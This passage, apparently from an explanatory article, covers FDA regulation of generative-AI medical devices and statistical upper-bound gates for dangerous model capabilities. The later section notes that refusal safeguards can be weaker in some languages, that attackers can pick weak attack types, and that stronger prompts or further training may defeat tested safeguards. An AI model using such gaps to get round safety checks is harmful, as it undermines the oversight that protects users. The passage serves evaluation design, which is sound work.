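The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if developers monitor their devices more closely after release. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for changes in performance. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, though hospitals, insurers and others might have a role.

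Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports the trade. Its main argument is that a study before release tests one version of a device on one group of patients, and the company that supplies the underlying language model may later change that model without warning. It also argues that large studies can bankrupt a company before it has anything to sell. In 2024 the page's author proposed a nightly comparison against test cases written and graded by other models.

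Changes to models are a good reason to monitor every device, but a weaker reason to test less before deployment, because the first version can also fail. Nightly tests would catch sudden changes quickly, but test cases written by a language model may not resemble how patients with a rare dialect or poor literacy write.

Reviewing real conversations avoids that problem but can be slow. Suppose clinicians review 200 random conversations a month from a device that handles 5,000, and 3% of its users speak a particular dialect. The sample includes about six of their conversations a month, so it takes six months to reach the 36 that a 90% threshold requires. By then the device will have handled about 900 conversations with speakers of that dialect. If the reviewers select those conversations directly, they can have 36 in about a week.

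A lighter test before release is therefore easiest to justify under the same conditions as a provisional release for very small groups. One of those conditions is that errors are unlikely to cause immediate harm. An advice tool for poison ivy could meet it, but a tool that adjusts insulin could not, because a bad answer might seriously hurt the first patients who receive it.

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies responded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, with some refinements. It also wants the rules to reflect the experience of the hospitals and clinicians who will use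 these devices, and to centre on patient safety and clinician oversight. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### Upper bounds for dangerous capabilities

A gate can also concern something a model should be unable to do, such as breaking into a computer network. The threshold is then a maximum, as with the errors of an oximeter, and the upper confidence bound has to be below it.

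If a model fails all 20 independent attempts, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%, so it could still succeed about one time in seven. To get an upper bound of 5% or less, the developer needs 59 attempts without a success. Similarly, 20 right answers out of 20 give a lower bound of about 86%.

A developer who instead blocks release only when the danger is statistically significant makes the same mistake as the face recognition tests. With 20 attempts and a maximum success rate of 5%, this rule blocks a model only if it succeeds at least four times. A model with a true success rate of 10%, twice the maximum, would pass about 87% of the time. Under the upper-bound rule with 59 attempts, it would pass about 0.2% of the time. But the upper-bound rule would also block a harmless model with a true success rate of 1% almost half the time.

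The maximum also has to reflect how many times an attacker can try. If 2% of attempts succeed, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 attempts without a success.

Averages can also hide danger. If a model never succeeds at nine kinds of attack and succeeds half the time at the tenth, its average success rate is 5%. Safeguards may also work in one language and fail in another. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 70% in a language that makes up 5% of the test. The overall refusal rate is still about 97.6%, but an attacker can choose the weaker language. A gate should therefore require the upper bound on the harmful success rate to be below the allowed maximum for each kind of attack and each language.

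Even then, the bound applies only to the methods that the testers used. An attacker who writes better prompts, adds tools or trains the model further may succeed where the testers failed, and more attempts with the same methods would not reveal this weakness. Testers need to try the strongest methods they can find before they count failures.
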